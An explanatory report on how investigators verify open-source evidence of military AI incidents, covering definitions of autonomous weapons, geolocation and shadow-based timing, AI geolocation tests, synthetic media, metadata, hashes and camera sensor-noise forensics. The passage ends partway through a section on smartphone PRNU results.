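# Verifying open-source evidence about military AI incidents in an age of synthetic media

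## What is open-source evidence, and what counts as a military AI incident?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images for possible targets, to rank those targets for commanders, to steer weapons in flight and, in a few cases, to choose what a weapon hits. When one of these systems contributes to killing civilians, the force that used it holds most of the records, including the software, its logs and the names of the people who approved the strike. Everyone else starts with phone videos, commercial satellite images and photographs of wreckage. Journalists and human rights groups have become skilled at testing that material, but it is less clear how much they can learn from it about what an AI system did. AI-generated video has also raised doubts about whether the material is real.

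### Open-source evidence and the people who gather it

Open-source evidence is information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as posted videos, commercial satellite images and published records, and that investigators use to establish facts. Alexa Koenig, a human rights researcher at Berkeley, and her co-author list three ways of getting it, "observation, request, or payment", and exclude anything obtained illegally or through legal process. A photograph of wreckage on a public social media page is open-source evidence, but the same wreckage shown by officials to invited reporters is not, and neither is a message that a witness sends to an investigator who asked for it. Hacked and leaked files are harder to classify. Under OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), the United Nations manual for this work, they are technically open once they are public, though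 law or ethics may still restrict their use. This matters for AI incidents because the most useful document may be one that nobody had permission to release.

The practice grew with smartphones and social media. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, people in Libya, Egypt, Syria and elsewhere posted large amounts of video, and newsrooms did not know which of it to trust. Storyful, a Dublin company, began checking clips for them. Malachy Browne, who worked there and later co-founded the visual investigations team at the *New York Times*, described this early period to the Reuters Institute. Other pioneers, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, were independent groups such as Bellingcat (a collective of online investigators), Airwars (which tracks civilian harm from military action) and Forensic Architecture (which reconstructs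 events in space from images and testimony). Their work grew during the Syrian civil war because reporting in person had become too dangerous. Large newsrooms, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch then built their own teams, and volunteers mapped strikes from home. Official investigators also came to need this material, since they often start long after the event or cannot enter the country where it happened.

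### Three kinds of incident

The phrase "military AI incident" covers at least three things, and investigators have to look for evidence of each in a different place.

In one kind of military AI incident, an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks a target without further human choice. It can attack the wrong target without malfunctioning. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Software that matched the bus to its target list would have identified the vehicle correctly but would not have detected that the soldiers had left.

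In another kind of incident, a decision-support system (software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide) proposes a wrong target and people approve it. The fault may lie with the software, with old data that somebody fed into it, or with an officer who approved the proposal too quickly. The weapon itself may have no AI on board, in which case its wreckage does not show how the target was selected. This is why outsiders found it so hard to establish what part AI had played in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

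The remaining kind of incident is a malfunction, in testing or in use, in which the system does something its makers did not design it to do. For example, a drone might lose track of its position and crash into a house, or a tracking program might switch from the vehicle it was following to the one behind. Some malfunctions in use will also be cases of an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target. Failures in testing mostly happen on closed ranges, where no bystander is filming, so any count of incidents that relies on public footage will probably miss nearly all of them.

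"Wrong" can mean that the attack hit people or things that the law protects, or that it hit something the attacker did not intend to hit. Suppose a drone picks out a crowded market stall and destroys it. If the people who launched it wanted to hit the market, the drone worked, and this was a deliberate attack on civilians with an AI weapon. If they wanted to hit an army truck parked nearby, the drone failed. The video would be the same in both cases. To call an event an AI failure, an investigator needs to know something about what the attacker intended, and pictures of the result are poor evidence of that.

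### Where autonomy begins

Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon to a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. A weapon is fully autonomous under that definition if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* reproduces the Red Cross definition, which uses the same two functions, selecting and attacking targets, and describes them as critical.

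Governments have since come close to agreeing on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted one by consensus. It covers a combination of weapons and technical components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The description is not binding, and in November the convention's review conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

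The word "capable" in the UN wording matters to anyone investigating a strike. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon may therefore count as autonomous even if a person chose its target in a particular strike, so identifying it as an autonomous type does not show who chose the target.

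The other feature concerns instructions given in advance. Every weapon gets some, so a weapon can be autonomous even if a person set limits on it. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same experts, stated that a system still fits the description if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. In September the chair refined this by distinguishing a group of targets that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. A weapon that selects targets from such a class remains autonomous. "Those four trucks" would be a group, and "any truck in this valley" would be a class.

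This distinguishes autonomous weapons from two older and much more common arrangements. In the first, flight to fixed coordinates, a person enters a position and the weapon navigates to it. Even a sophisticated weapon that compares the ground below with stored images to stay on course hits whatever is at that point. The second, terminal guidance, is automatic steering in the last stretch of flight to a target that a person has already chosen. For example, a drone operator marks a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on, and the drone keeps following the vehicle even if the radio link drops.

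| Arrangement | What a person settles | What the machine settles | How the wrong thing gets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight to fixed coordinates | The exact point | The course to that point | The coordinates were bad, or the weapon missed |
| Terminal guidance | The object | Steering in the last stretch | The person chose badly, or the lock slipped to something else |
| Autonomous weapon | A class of targets, perhaps an area and a period | Which object to attack | The software took one thing for another, or the class was too broad |
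| Decision-support system | Whether to approve a proposal | Which targets to propose, and in what order | The proposal was bad and nobody caught it |

Real weapons do not always fit a single row of the table. A drone with terminal guidance and one that picks its own target by sight both need a camera and a small computer, so finding those parts in the debris does not by itself show which was used. In other cases, a person and the software each make part of the choice. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting, covers the Russian drones that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian experts and officials believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that on arrival the drone picks the final target, such as a propane tank. On this account, a person chose the station but not the tank. The *Times* called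 the drone fully autonomous, which is defensible on the UN wording because the software selected one object from a class. But the human decision to send the drone to a petrol station matters most morally, and a description that leaves it out would mislead.

The line between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is also unclear. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that an earlier UN draft would not cover AI used to inform targeting decisions, as Israel has reportedly done in Gaza. That seems right for software whose output goes to a person. However, Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the final text is looser than the drafts. The drafts required the components to form a "functionally integrated" whole, which would exclude a weather station supplying data to a missile battery that could fire without it.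 The adopted text requires only that the components operate together. Sari gives the hypothetical example of a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons in which one node finds a candidate target, another validates it and a third attacks, with the roles changing as circumstances change. Which combination amounts to an autonomous weapon could then vary from one engagement to the next. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. If Sari is right, the same program might be a decision-support system at one time and part of an autonomous weapon at another, and an outsider would need the network's records to know which it was in a particular incident.

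### Four claims an investigation may try to prove

Reports of AI incidents often run together several claims that need different evidence. In rising order of difficulty, an investigation may try to prove that:

1. an event happened at this place and time;
2. this party's weapon did it;
3. the weapon, or the process that chose its target, contained this AI system;
4. that system caused the harm.

Browne described much the same order of work to the Reuters Institute, using the bombing of a school in Iran as his example. His team first asks whether the event happened, then what exactly happened, then who carried it out. The early steps rely mostly on two techniques, geolocation and chronolocation. Geolocation means working out where an image was taken by matching what it shows to maps and satellite images. Chronolocation means using shadows, weather, upload times or visible events to work out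 when it was taken. Both suit open-source evidence well because anyone can check a skyline or a shadow.

Attribution, which means establishing which party used the weapon, is already harder. When an explosion hit the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, bystanders' videos showed that it had happened but not who was responsible. Experienced teams then published findings that in some cases contradicted one another, and corrections followed, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Wreckage can help with attribution. In an investigation cited in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Guide to Investigating Tech and AI in Modern Warfare*, Amnesty International identified Chinese-made guided munitions from bomb fragments in Sudan. But the fragments point to a manufacturer, and identifying the force that dropped the bomb takes further evidence.

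Investigators mostly have to look beyond the scene of the attack to establish that an AI system was present. A computer in the debris may be enough if the AI was on board the weapon, but a system running in an office leaves no debris to find. Iain Overton, who wrote the guide, tells reporters to work backwards "from harm to system", through procurement records, cloud-service agreements and software updates. This is sound advice, though a contract shows only that a force had the software, not whether anyone used it in the attack.

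Causation is the hardest of the four, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the software. Even if a targeting cell indisputably used a particular program and the program listed the building, the cell might have attacked the building anyway. An analyst might have marked it years earlier, with the program merely repeating the entry, or three people might have reviewed the proposal and each had independent grounds for approving it. The comparison is simpler for an autonomous weapon, because no one intervened between the software's output and the attack, but an investigator still has to rule out that a person had chosen the target beforehand.

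With logs, investigators could answer many of these questions. Under the UN experts' text, autonomous weapons should be traceable and explainable, and the Red Cross wants states to keep those requirements. But the December 2025 draft referred to "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents, so a state could satisfy it without telling the public anything. Turkey joined the consensus in September but put on record that nothing in the report should oblige a state to share source code or training data, which are among the materials an outsider would most want to see.

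Footage is mainly evidence for the first two claims, that the event happened and that a given party's weapon did it. It provides a little evidence about the others. A drone that circles and then changes its aim was evidently guided by something that could see, but a drone flown by a pilot with a headset would look the same on video. Footage filmed from the street also doesn't show how a target list was approved.

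### Two ways synthetic media could do damage

Synthetic media is images, video or sound that AI has generated or altered. It could damage an investigation by leading people to believe false evidence, such as a generated clip of a strike that never took place, or footage of a real explosion with another side's missile edited in. It could also lead people to disbelieve real evidence because they know that such clips exist. A wrongdoer can then benefit from calling real evidence fake, without having to fake anything. This advantage is called the liar's dividend.

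Investigators have several technical ways to tell real files from generated ones. Metadata is information stored with a file, such as when, where and on what device it was made. Sensor noise, also called PRNU, is the faint, fixed pattern that a particular camera's sensor leaves in every picture it takes. A detector is software that estimates whether a file was generated or altered by AI. Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits, made under an industry standard called C2PA. All of these concern the file itself, so they cannot show that a genuine video of a burning building has the right caption. Asked about the present climate of doubt, Browne mentioned real images reused "with a twist" along with fake ones.

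Reducing one of these two dangers increases the other. An editor who is afraid of publishing a fake can demand more proof, such as the original file, a second angle or a named witness. Each demand will keep out some fakes but also some genuine clips, which will tend to come from places where only one person was filming and cannot safely give a name.

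## How do investigators establish where and when footage was taken?

An investigator with a new clip first saves the file. Posts disappear and platforms strip out metadata, so Poynter (2026) advises reporters to download the original at once instead of recording it from a screen. Soon afterward, the investigator looks for older copies of the clip, because war footage often turns out to be a real recording of some other event.

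### From a clip to a point on the map

New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) used reverse image search, which finds images similar to a given picture, to check a video of the Minab school filmed after the strike. It ran screenshots from several points in the video through Google, Bing and Yandex and found no copy from before 28 February 2026, the day of the strike. This is limited evidence that the video was new, because search engines miss much of what people post in messaging channels. Finding a single older copy, however, is enough to refute a caption that says footage shows a recent event.

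The reporter then looked for the location. A source had said that the school stood beside a naval base on Resalat Boulevard. The reporter searched along that road in Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers, and after about half an hour found a building whose outline and large trees matched the video. The same kind of comparison discredited another picture, which had circulated as proof that a misfired Iranian missile had hit the school. It came from Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away, and showed snow-capped mountains that are not visible from Minab.

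Jarvis and Taylor, in *Struck by a Drone, Verified by Humans*, had far fewer clues. On 4 March 2022 the Russian defence ministry published a 38-second video of what it called a drone strike on a Ukrainian battalion's command post in the Donetsk region. The footage was grainy and partly thermal. Jarvis and Taylor listed the features that would also appear on a map. A small river, narrower than a building, ran beside distinct houses and right up to a straight road that looked like a dirt road, in a thinly populated area. They sketched this layout to help them remember its proportions, and guessed that an arrow on the drone's display pointed north so they could align the sketch with the map. They then used a free tool to extract every river in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions from OpenStreetMap, and followed the rivers square by square on a grid with help from volunteers on Twitter. They found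 the spot in the town of Starohnativka, and the match confirmed their guess about the arrow.

Bellingcat (2023) offers a search tool that takes a list of features and returns candidate places. In its demonstration, the picture showed tram tracks curving past a fountain, and the eighth candidate had the same curve. Google Street View photographs showed the same junction, but the fountain was dry and the corner shop had a different name. Bellingcat was right to accept the match despite these differences, because water and shop signs change more often than tracks and street corners do. Tracks that curved the other way would have counted against the match.

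The number of features investigators need to match depends on how ordinary those features are. A contributor to the Verification Handbook located a video from Tiji, in Libya, using very few, because the satellite image showed only one major road through the town and one mosque on it, and the positions of the minaret, the dome and a nearby wall matched the video. In open country, investigators can match the terrain instead. When the government of Cameroon dismissed a video of an execution as fake and said it came from elsewhere, a BBC team matched the ridgeline behind the victims in Google Earth, then a kink in the path and the buildings beside it, one of its members told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

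A second investigator should then repeat the work, ideally with the clip but not the coordinates, because it is easy to see a resemblance in a place a colleague has already marked. Two other investigators, Chris Osieck and one who posts as Anno Nemo, arrived at the same coordinates for the Minab school as the *New Lines* reporter, and the three treated this as strengthening the result. The agreement does strengthen it, but the reporter had seen a stranger's match on Telegram before finishing, so at least one of the three checks was not blind.

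### Sightlines

Once investigators have identified a building in a video, they also want to know where the camera was. This is partly to check that the view is possible and partly because they can use a camera with a known position to take measurements.

Investigators can locate a camera most easily when two identified landmarks line up in the footage, such as a water tower directly behind a minaret. On a map, the camera must lie on the straight line through both, on the minaret's side. A second aligned pair gives another line, and the camera is where the two lines cross.

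If no landmarks line up in the picture, the investigator has to work from their directions. In an undistorted picture W pixels wide, taken by a level camera with a horizontal field of view F, an object x pixels from the centre lies at an angle of arctan(2x · tan(F/2) / W) from the direction the camera points. If the investigator also knows the compass direction of the view, perhaps from a shadow, each landmark gives a line on the map running back towards the camera, and the camera is where two of these lines cross. Without a compass direction, the investigator knows only the angles between landmarks and needs at least three of them, because two landmarks appear the same angle apart from every point on a circular arc. A third landmark gives another arc, and the camera is where the arcs cross. This fails only if the camera and all three landmarks lie on one circle.

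Investigators who know where two cameras stood can locate an explosion that both recorded. Suppose camera B is one kilometre east of camera A, and the flash appears due north-east from A and due north-west from B. The two lines of sight cross 500 metres east and 500 metres north of A. An error of one degree in the direction from A would shift its line about 12 metres sideways at that distance. Because the lines cross at a right angle, the estimated location would move by about the same amount. If they crossed at only 10°, the same sideways shift would move the estimate by some 70 metres, which could place the explosion at a school instead of the naval base next to it.

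Forensic Architecture used this geometry to investigate the explosion at the port of Beirut on 4 August 2020. PetaPixel's *Forensic Experts Used Photos and Videos From Social Media* (2020) describes how the researchers began with a photograph posted at 5:54 p.m., used visual markers to locate the camera, and worked out its cone of vision, the part of the city visible to the lens. By placing many cameras in a 3D model of the city, they traced the smoke to its source within Warehouse 12. They also used the smoke to synchronise the clips, since a plume changes shape from second to second and videos that show the same shape must have been filmed at the same moment.

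Investigators can also use sound to align videos. The *Minnesota Star Tribune* aligned bystanders' videos of two shootings in Minneapolis by matching the spikes that each gunshot left in the soundtrack, according to Poynter. Sound takes about a second to travel 340 metres, so delays make the alignment slightly inaccurate when phones are far apart. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a system that uses the same delays to estimate a shooter's position from as few as three phones.

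### Shadows and dates

Putting the Minab strikes in order requires times to the minute, but most evidence gives only a range at first. Footage must have been taken before its earliest upload and after the appearance of anything new it shows, such as a new roof or a burnt-out shop. Bellingcat's *Chronolocation* (2023) recommends comparing the picture with dated reference images when there are no shadows to measure.

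Where there are shadows, trigonometry narrows the range. The elevation of the sun, meaning its angle above the horizon, follows from any upright object:

tan(elevation) = height / shadow length

Only the ratio matters, so the investigator can measure both lengths on the screen, provided that the object and its shadow lie roughly at right angles to the camera, the ground is level and the lens does not distort much. The elevation then gives the time through a further formula:

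sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) · sin(declination) + cos(latitude) · cos(declination) · cos(hour angle)

Investigators get the latitude from the geolocation, so they usually establish the place before the time. The declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon on a given date. The hour angle is the time before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest, converted to degrees at 15° per hour.

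A hypothetical clip shows a 10-metre pole at 47.8° N on 6 July, when the sun's declination is about 22.65°.

| | At solar noon | Three hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation of the sun | 64.9° | 46.4° |
| Length of the shadow | 4.7 m | 9.5 m |
| Error in time if the measured shadow is 1 m too long | about 79 minutes | about 18 minutes |
| Error in time if the measured shadow is 1 m too short | no time that day fits | about 20 minutes |

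Shadow length is a much weaker guide to the time around midday because the sun's height hardly changes then. For a photograph taken on 18 March 2025, Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2* reports that the sun's elevation changed by one degree between 12:30 and 13:30, but by ten degrees between 8:30 and 9:30. Near noon, the shadow's direction is more useful because it changes fastest then. Investigators also need to convert solar time to clock time. At 35° E, for example, solar noon on 6 July falls at about 12:44 Ukrainian summer time.

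Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) tested the shadow-length method on a photograph from Jerusalem and calculated a time of 09:37, six minutes before the camera's recorded time of 09:43. For a video still from Zabid, Yemen, showing people watching an airstrike in May 2015, the calculation gave 16:14. There was no recorded time to check this against, but moving the time by 15 minutes either way changed the ratio of shadow to height from 1.74 to 1.51 or 2.02, a difference that would be hard to miss. One photograph with a known time is weak evidence for any general accuracy figure. Bellingcat's advice to report a window of time instead of a single minute seems right.

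The formula gives two possible times of day, because the cosine is the same three hours before noon as three hours after. Investigators can tell which time is correct from the direction of the shadow. North of the tropics, shadows point west of north in the morning and east of north in the afternoon. Once investigators know the location, they can use a map to find north.

Shadows leave a similar ambiguity about the date, because the sun takes the same path on two dates equally far from the solstice. For the made-up clip, the other date is about 6 June. An upload on 6 July would not rule out the June date, because the clip might have been a month old. A visible change between the two dates would help, such as a wheat field turning yellow or a wall losing its windows on a known day. Shadows are also a poor guide to the date because they change slowly at that time of year. Ten days after 6 July,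 the pole's noon shadow would be less than 30 centimetres longer.

DroneXL's *How to geolocate drone videos* (2022) describes how an analyst dated a drone video connected with China's crackdown on minorities. The sun's position matched both 20 August and 22 April. The analyst used satellite images to work out the year. Paving that began in June 2019 had not started in the video, and the crackdown began in 2017, which left 2017 and 2018. Two small bushes in the video appeared in the satellite image from 2018 but not in the one from 2017, so the analyst settled on a day around 20 August 2018.

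An investigator who already knows the time can also use the sun to test a claimed location, as GIJN points out. An error of one degree in the sun's elevation corresponds to about 111 kilometres on the ground, so this method can rule out a country but can't identify a street.

### How well AI models find places

These methods require some idea of where to search. When investigators have none, AI models can help because they have learned a great deal about vegetation, road markings and scripts. In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests on such models using 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, which came from every continent and only some of which showed signs or landmarks. Two months later it repeated the trial with newer models, 24 in all, and left out five photographs it had published in the meantime. It scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for the right neighbourhood, trail or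 landmark.

GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which republished the results of a test on twenty holiday photographs, reports that Google's AI Mode did best. OpenAI's GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the older OpenAI model that had won in June. Only AI Mode recognised the Dutch beach of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many older models had chosen nearby Scheveningen, where the Ferris wheel stands on a pier, and GPT-5 chose France. Most models invented something at some point, and even the best sometimes confidently named the wrong place. The sample was small and included no photographs of streets after an airstrike.

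*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) was a larger and more controlled test. It gave 23 models 282 tasks in an offline copy of Street View, where they could turn, zoom and move along the road but could not search the web. For 42 of the tasks, it had human guesses for comparison from the world finals of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street scene is. A perfect guess scores 5,000 points, and the score falls with distance from the true location. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, the score for a guess about 207 kilometres off. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, the score for a guess about 70 kilometres off. The conditions differed, since the players had one minute and a map while the models had up to forty steps and no map. The test also did not include the newest models.

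The scoring formula matters more to an investigator than the ranking, because a guess 10 kilometres off earns 4,967 points out of 5,000. A model could therefore beat every champion without finding the building. High scores show that a model can suggest where to look. The best models were right 35% of the time on tasks that resemble the next stage of the work, where they had to find, read or count an object outside their first view.

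Models will probably also do worse in wars than in games. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they were better at locating images from North America and Western Europe than from places with less online material, and most successful with urban street scenes and landmarks. Researchers at Georgia Tech, who worked with the GeoGuessr champion Radu Casapu, found that models were almost as good as the top players at naming the place but poor at explaining why. This is a serious defect in an investigation, because a second person would need those reasons to check the answer. In a test reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, models did better on location than on date, and a model that got the place wrong often got the date wrong too.

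AI models may also match synthetic scenes to real places or accept false dates. Staff of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, describe two tests in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* (OSINT is open-source intelligence). In the first, they generated a grainy night-time clip of a "Gaza border" and gave it to ChatGPT, which suggested two real crossings, Erez and Kerem Shalom, and did not notice that the clip was artificial. In the second, they used an AI tool to restore a burnt-out shopping centre in a photograph from Kut, Iraq, and added a timestamp from three months after the fire. Gemini judged the shadows and street life consistent with the false time, and mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the building still looked like that.

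It therefore makes sense to use AI for leads. In *From London to Java*, Full Fact traced a viral clip to Temboro, Indonesia. AI helped with the search, but no model could supply matching coordinates. The fact-checkers had to look for the exact street themselves, using an angled entrance in a wall, a line of trees and a tiled building with green lintels.

### What a match proves

A real street has many details that nobody would think to invent, and a model that generates the street from a text prompt will get most of them wrong. In February 2026 a video circulated that purported to show the street in Arizona where Nancy Guthrie had been kidnapped. Lead Stories' *Video does not show Nancy Guthrie street or kidnapping* (2026) compared it with Street View and with live drone footage from a news channel. The real street has no pavements, painted parking spaces or centre line. A wholly invented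 scene will seldom closely match an ordinary place, so a close match is good evidence that the background is real.

Geolocation cannot show whether someone has added something to a genuine recording. A forger can insert a missile and leave the buildings unchanged, much as someone added a soldier with a Russian flag to drone footage of Bilyi Kolodiaz, according to The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains*. A video of an Israeli strike in Tajrish, in Tehran, in June 2025 remains disputed for this reason. Investigators matched the buildings, and one pinpointed the coordinates of both explosions, but detection specialists whom WITNESS consulted found local blurring and thought the blast affected passing motorcycles unnaturally. Nobody disputes that the strike happened, but more geolocation will not settle whether this recording of it is genuine.

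Matching a video to a place also doesn't confirm its caption, even if the video is unaltered. Jarvis and Taylor found the place in the Russian ministry's clip, but the munition's angle of approach suggested to them that the drone that filmed the strike had not fired it. To test an object in the foreground, an investigator needs another record of it, such as debris or a view from a different camera. If a missile appears in two clips, it must lie where the sightlines from both cameras cross at that moment, so a forger would have to alter both clips consistently.

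Video generators that work from maps and street images make a matching background weaker evidence of where footage was filmed. *CityRAG* (Chou, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model trained on Street View images from eight cities. A user supplies a starting picture and a route, the system retrieves archived images along that route, and the model generates a journey of up to several minutes past the real buildings. From a picture taken on Westminster Bridge, it produced Big Ben and the Houses of Parliament as the view turned left, where an ordinary video model invented something else. London was not among the training cities, and the researchers saw no loss of quality there. Google's *Three new ways to build with real-world imagery and AI* (2026) announced a related tool for selected customers. It uses Street View to generate images of real places in the United States, which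 users can then animate.

For streets with dense public coverage, a match with Street View is now weaker evidence than it was. The change is smaller so far for most war zones, because CityRAG needs images of the route it reproduces, and Mao and colleagues note that Street View is scarce or absent in mainland China and much of Russia and Africa. However, an army that controls a town could collect its own images. It could also alter a real recording, which is easier and does not require such a system.

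Investigators also need to check the reference images. In July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that generated altered satellite views from typed requests, and withdrew it a day later. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that its journalists had easily produced a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. Such an image keeps the real coastline and roads, so it would pass a comparison of fixed features. Investigators should therefore open the reference image at its source and never rely on someone else's screenshot.

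A forger who copies archived images can be caught because those images show a place as it was on a particular date. BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* describes a fake satellite image in which every parked car was exactly where it stood in the original. CityRAG would avoid this mistake because it is trained to take cars and weather from the starting picture, but it would probably still reproduce a building that has come down since the archived images were taken. Footage is most persuasive when it matches something no forger could have copied at the time, such as a new hole in a roof that first appears in a satellite image taken after the video went online.

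## What can the file and the physics of the sensor prove?

Forensic scientists designed most tests of image files for criminal cases, where police have the original pictures on a suspect's phone. Someone investigating an airstrike more often has a clip that has passed through several phones and a social network, losing much of the information these tests need. Measurements of speed, sound and damage require less from the file because they depend only on the recorded picture and sound.

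### Metadata

A phone writes EXIF metadata into every photograph. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020), a guide from Amnesty International's verification team, lists the contents as image size, date, time and camera settings, plus coordinates if the phone's location service was on. If an unaltered original includes coordinates, an investigator can read in seconds a location that might otherwise take hours to work out.

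However, these metadata fields are about as easy to edit as to read. On a Windows computer, editing them takes a right-click and some typing. Coordinates that match the claimed location therefore add little evidence if the person who supplied the file wanted to deceive. A mismatch between the metadata and the claim needs an explanation, but it may be an innocent one, such as a phone clock set to the wrong time zone.

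The layout of a photograph's metadata takes more skill to fake than its content. *Source Camera Identification* (Klier and Baier, 2025) describes a study of iPhone photographs that used only the number of entries in each part of the file's header. These counts identified the operating system version 82% of the time and the phone model 65% of the time. System versions have release dates, so a photograph made with a version released in May cannot show an attack in April. But because the method got the version wrong 18% of the time, a date inferred this way needs other evidence to support it.

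Most social platforms delete metadata because it can expose the person who took the picture. In 2016 IPTC, an international body that sets technical standards for news, tested 15 social media sites and found that some of the most popular ones removed metadata. YouTube also re-encodes each video and discards the uploaded file. According to Magnet Forensics' *Getting to the source*, an investigator downloads the third version of the video, with new metadata.

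A forwarded clip normally has no useful metadata. An investigator who can reach the witness may ask for the original. WhatsApp preserves the metadata if the witness sends the picture as a document instead of from the photo gallery. The Citizen Evidence Lab warns that the time, place and device details can together identify the photographer, so the witness has to understand the risk before sending the file.

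### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from every bit of a file. The common SHA-256 method gives 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one pixel produces a completely different code, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same code. If an investigator records the hash when saving a clip, anyone can recalculate it years later and confirm that the file has not changed.

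The hash shows nothing about the clip's history before it was hashed, so even a generated video can have a valid one. Nor does it prove when the investigator saved the file, since a dishonest investigator could alter the clip and calculate a new hash. Lodging the original hash with an outside party on the day of collection makes later alterations detectable. Storing the files where an intruder cannot replace both file and hash also helps, and OHCHR recommends that evidence platforms have a part with no internet connection.

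The Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence*, a guide to how international courts treat such evidence, lists hashes as an integrity check and treats provenance and metadata as separate questions. A legal commentator goes further in Contrario ICL's *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* (2026), arguing that a video with no metadata and no traceable acquisition history is not probative because the court cannot assess what it documents, where or when. The demand for acquisition logs and hashes is reasonable and easy to meet. But the claim about where and when is too strong, because investigators have used the buildings and shadows visible in many clips to establish both.

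The hash of a forwarded clip will not match that of the original or of a copy from another platform, because each re-encoding makes a different file. Hashes therefore cannot show that two posts come from the same recording.

### The sensor noise pattern

A camera sensor has millions of light-sensitive cells, and small manufacturing flaws make each one respond slightly more or less than it should. The flaws stay the same from picture to picture. Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024), in *Forensic Camera Identification*, give the standard model, which applies to each pixel separately:

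I = I₀(1 + K) + noise

Here I is the recorded brightness, I₀ is what a flawless sensor would have recorded, and K is the pixel's own error. The K values together make up the sensor noise pattern, or PRNU. If K is 0.01, the pixel records a true brightness of 200 as 202, but a true brightness of 20 as only 20.2. The pattern is therefore strongest in bright areas and almost absent from dark ones.

Nobody can observe I₀ directly, so the examiner approximates it by running the picture through a filter, F, that removes fine noise. Subtracting the result leaves a residual, W = I − F(I), which contains the pattern along with random noise and some leftover edges from the scene. To estimate K, the examiner combines the residuals of several pictures from the same camera:

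K̂ = Σ(Wᵢ × Iᵢ) / Σ(Iᵢ²)

The estimate of the sensor's fingerprint at each pixel is the slope of the line that best fits the residual against brightness, so bright pictures count for more. Random noise mostly cancels out because it differs from one picture to the next. With the 30 pictures Martin and colleagues used, it shrinks by a factor of about five and a half. Pictures of a clear bright sky work best because they have no edges to distort the estimate.

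The examiner then takes the residual of the disputed picture and compares it with the pattern that this camera should have left, I × K̂. A program slides one over the other and calculates the correlation at every position. If the camera took the picture, there should be a sharp peak where the two line up. The usual score is the peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE:

PCE = (correlation at the peak)² / (average squared correlation elsewhere)

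By convention a score above 60 is a match. The peak is then at least 7.7 times the typical size of the other correlations.

The threshold comes from a 2009 study in which Miroslav Goljan and colleagues tested more than a million Flickr photographs from about 6,900 cameras. They found 97.62% of true matches and wrongly matched about one picture in 42,000. Martin and colleagues point out that people upload their best pictures to Flickr, so the study included very few badly exposed ones. In their own test of 8,400 pictures from 28 phones, the false match rate was 0.08% for normally exposed pictures and 0.54%, or about one in 200, for underexposed ones. For overexposed pictures, the examiner would have missed 17% of the true matches. Footage of an explosion at night is often underexposed in one part and overexposed in another.

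### Modern phones and forwarded video

Phones now merge several exposures, blur backgrounds and sharpen detail, and this processing leaves patterns that many phones share. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, compared cameras with pictures other people took on the same model, using more than 33,000 Flickr images. At the threshold of 60, the false match rate was 0.1% for the iPhone 11 but 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro, 18.1% for one setting of the Samsung Galaxy S10 and 99.2% for the Fujifilm X-T30 camera. False matches often scored higher than typical true ones, so raising the threshold would not have solved the problem. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) traced false matches on several Samsung models to diagonal patterns, which examiners can avoid by using raw images, though few witnesses to an airstrike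 will have recorded any.

*A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 recent phones, comparing each only with others of the same model and software version. It also tried a new score, which is a picture's ordinary score for the suspected phone minus its average score against the other phones. Subtracting the average removes much of what the phones have in common. The table gives results for four of the paper's eight groups, with the threshold set so that 5% of wrong phones would match.

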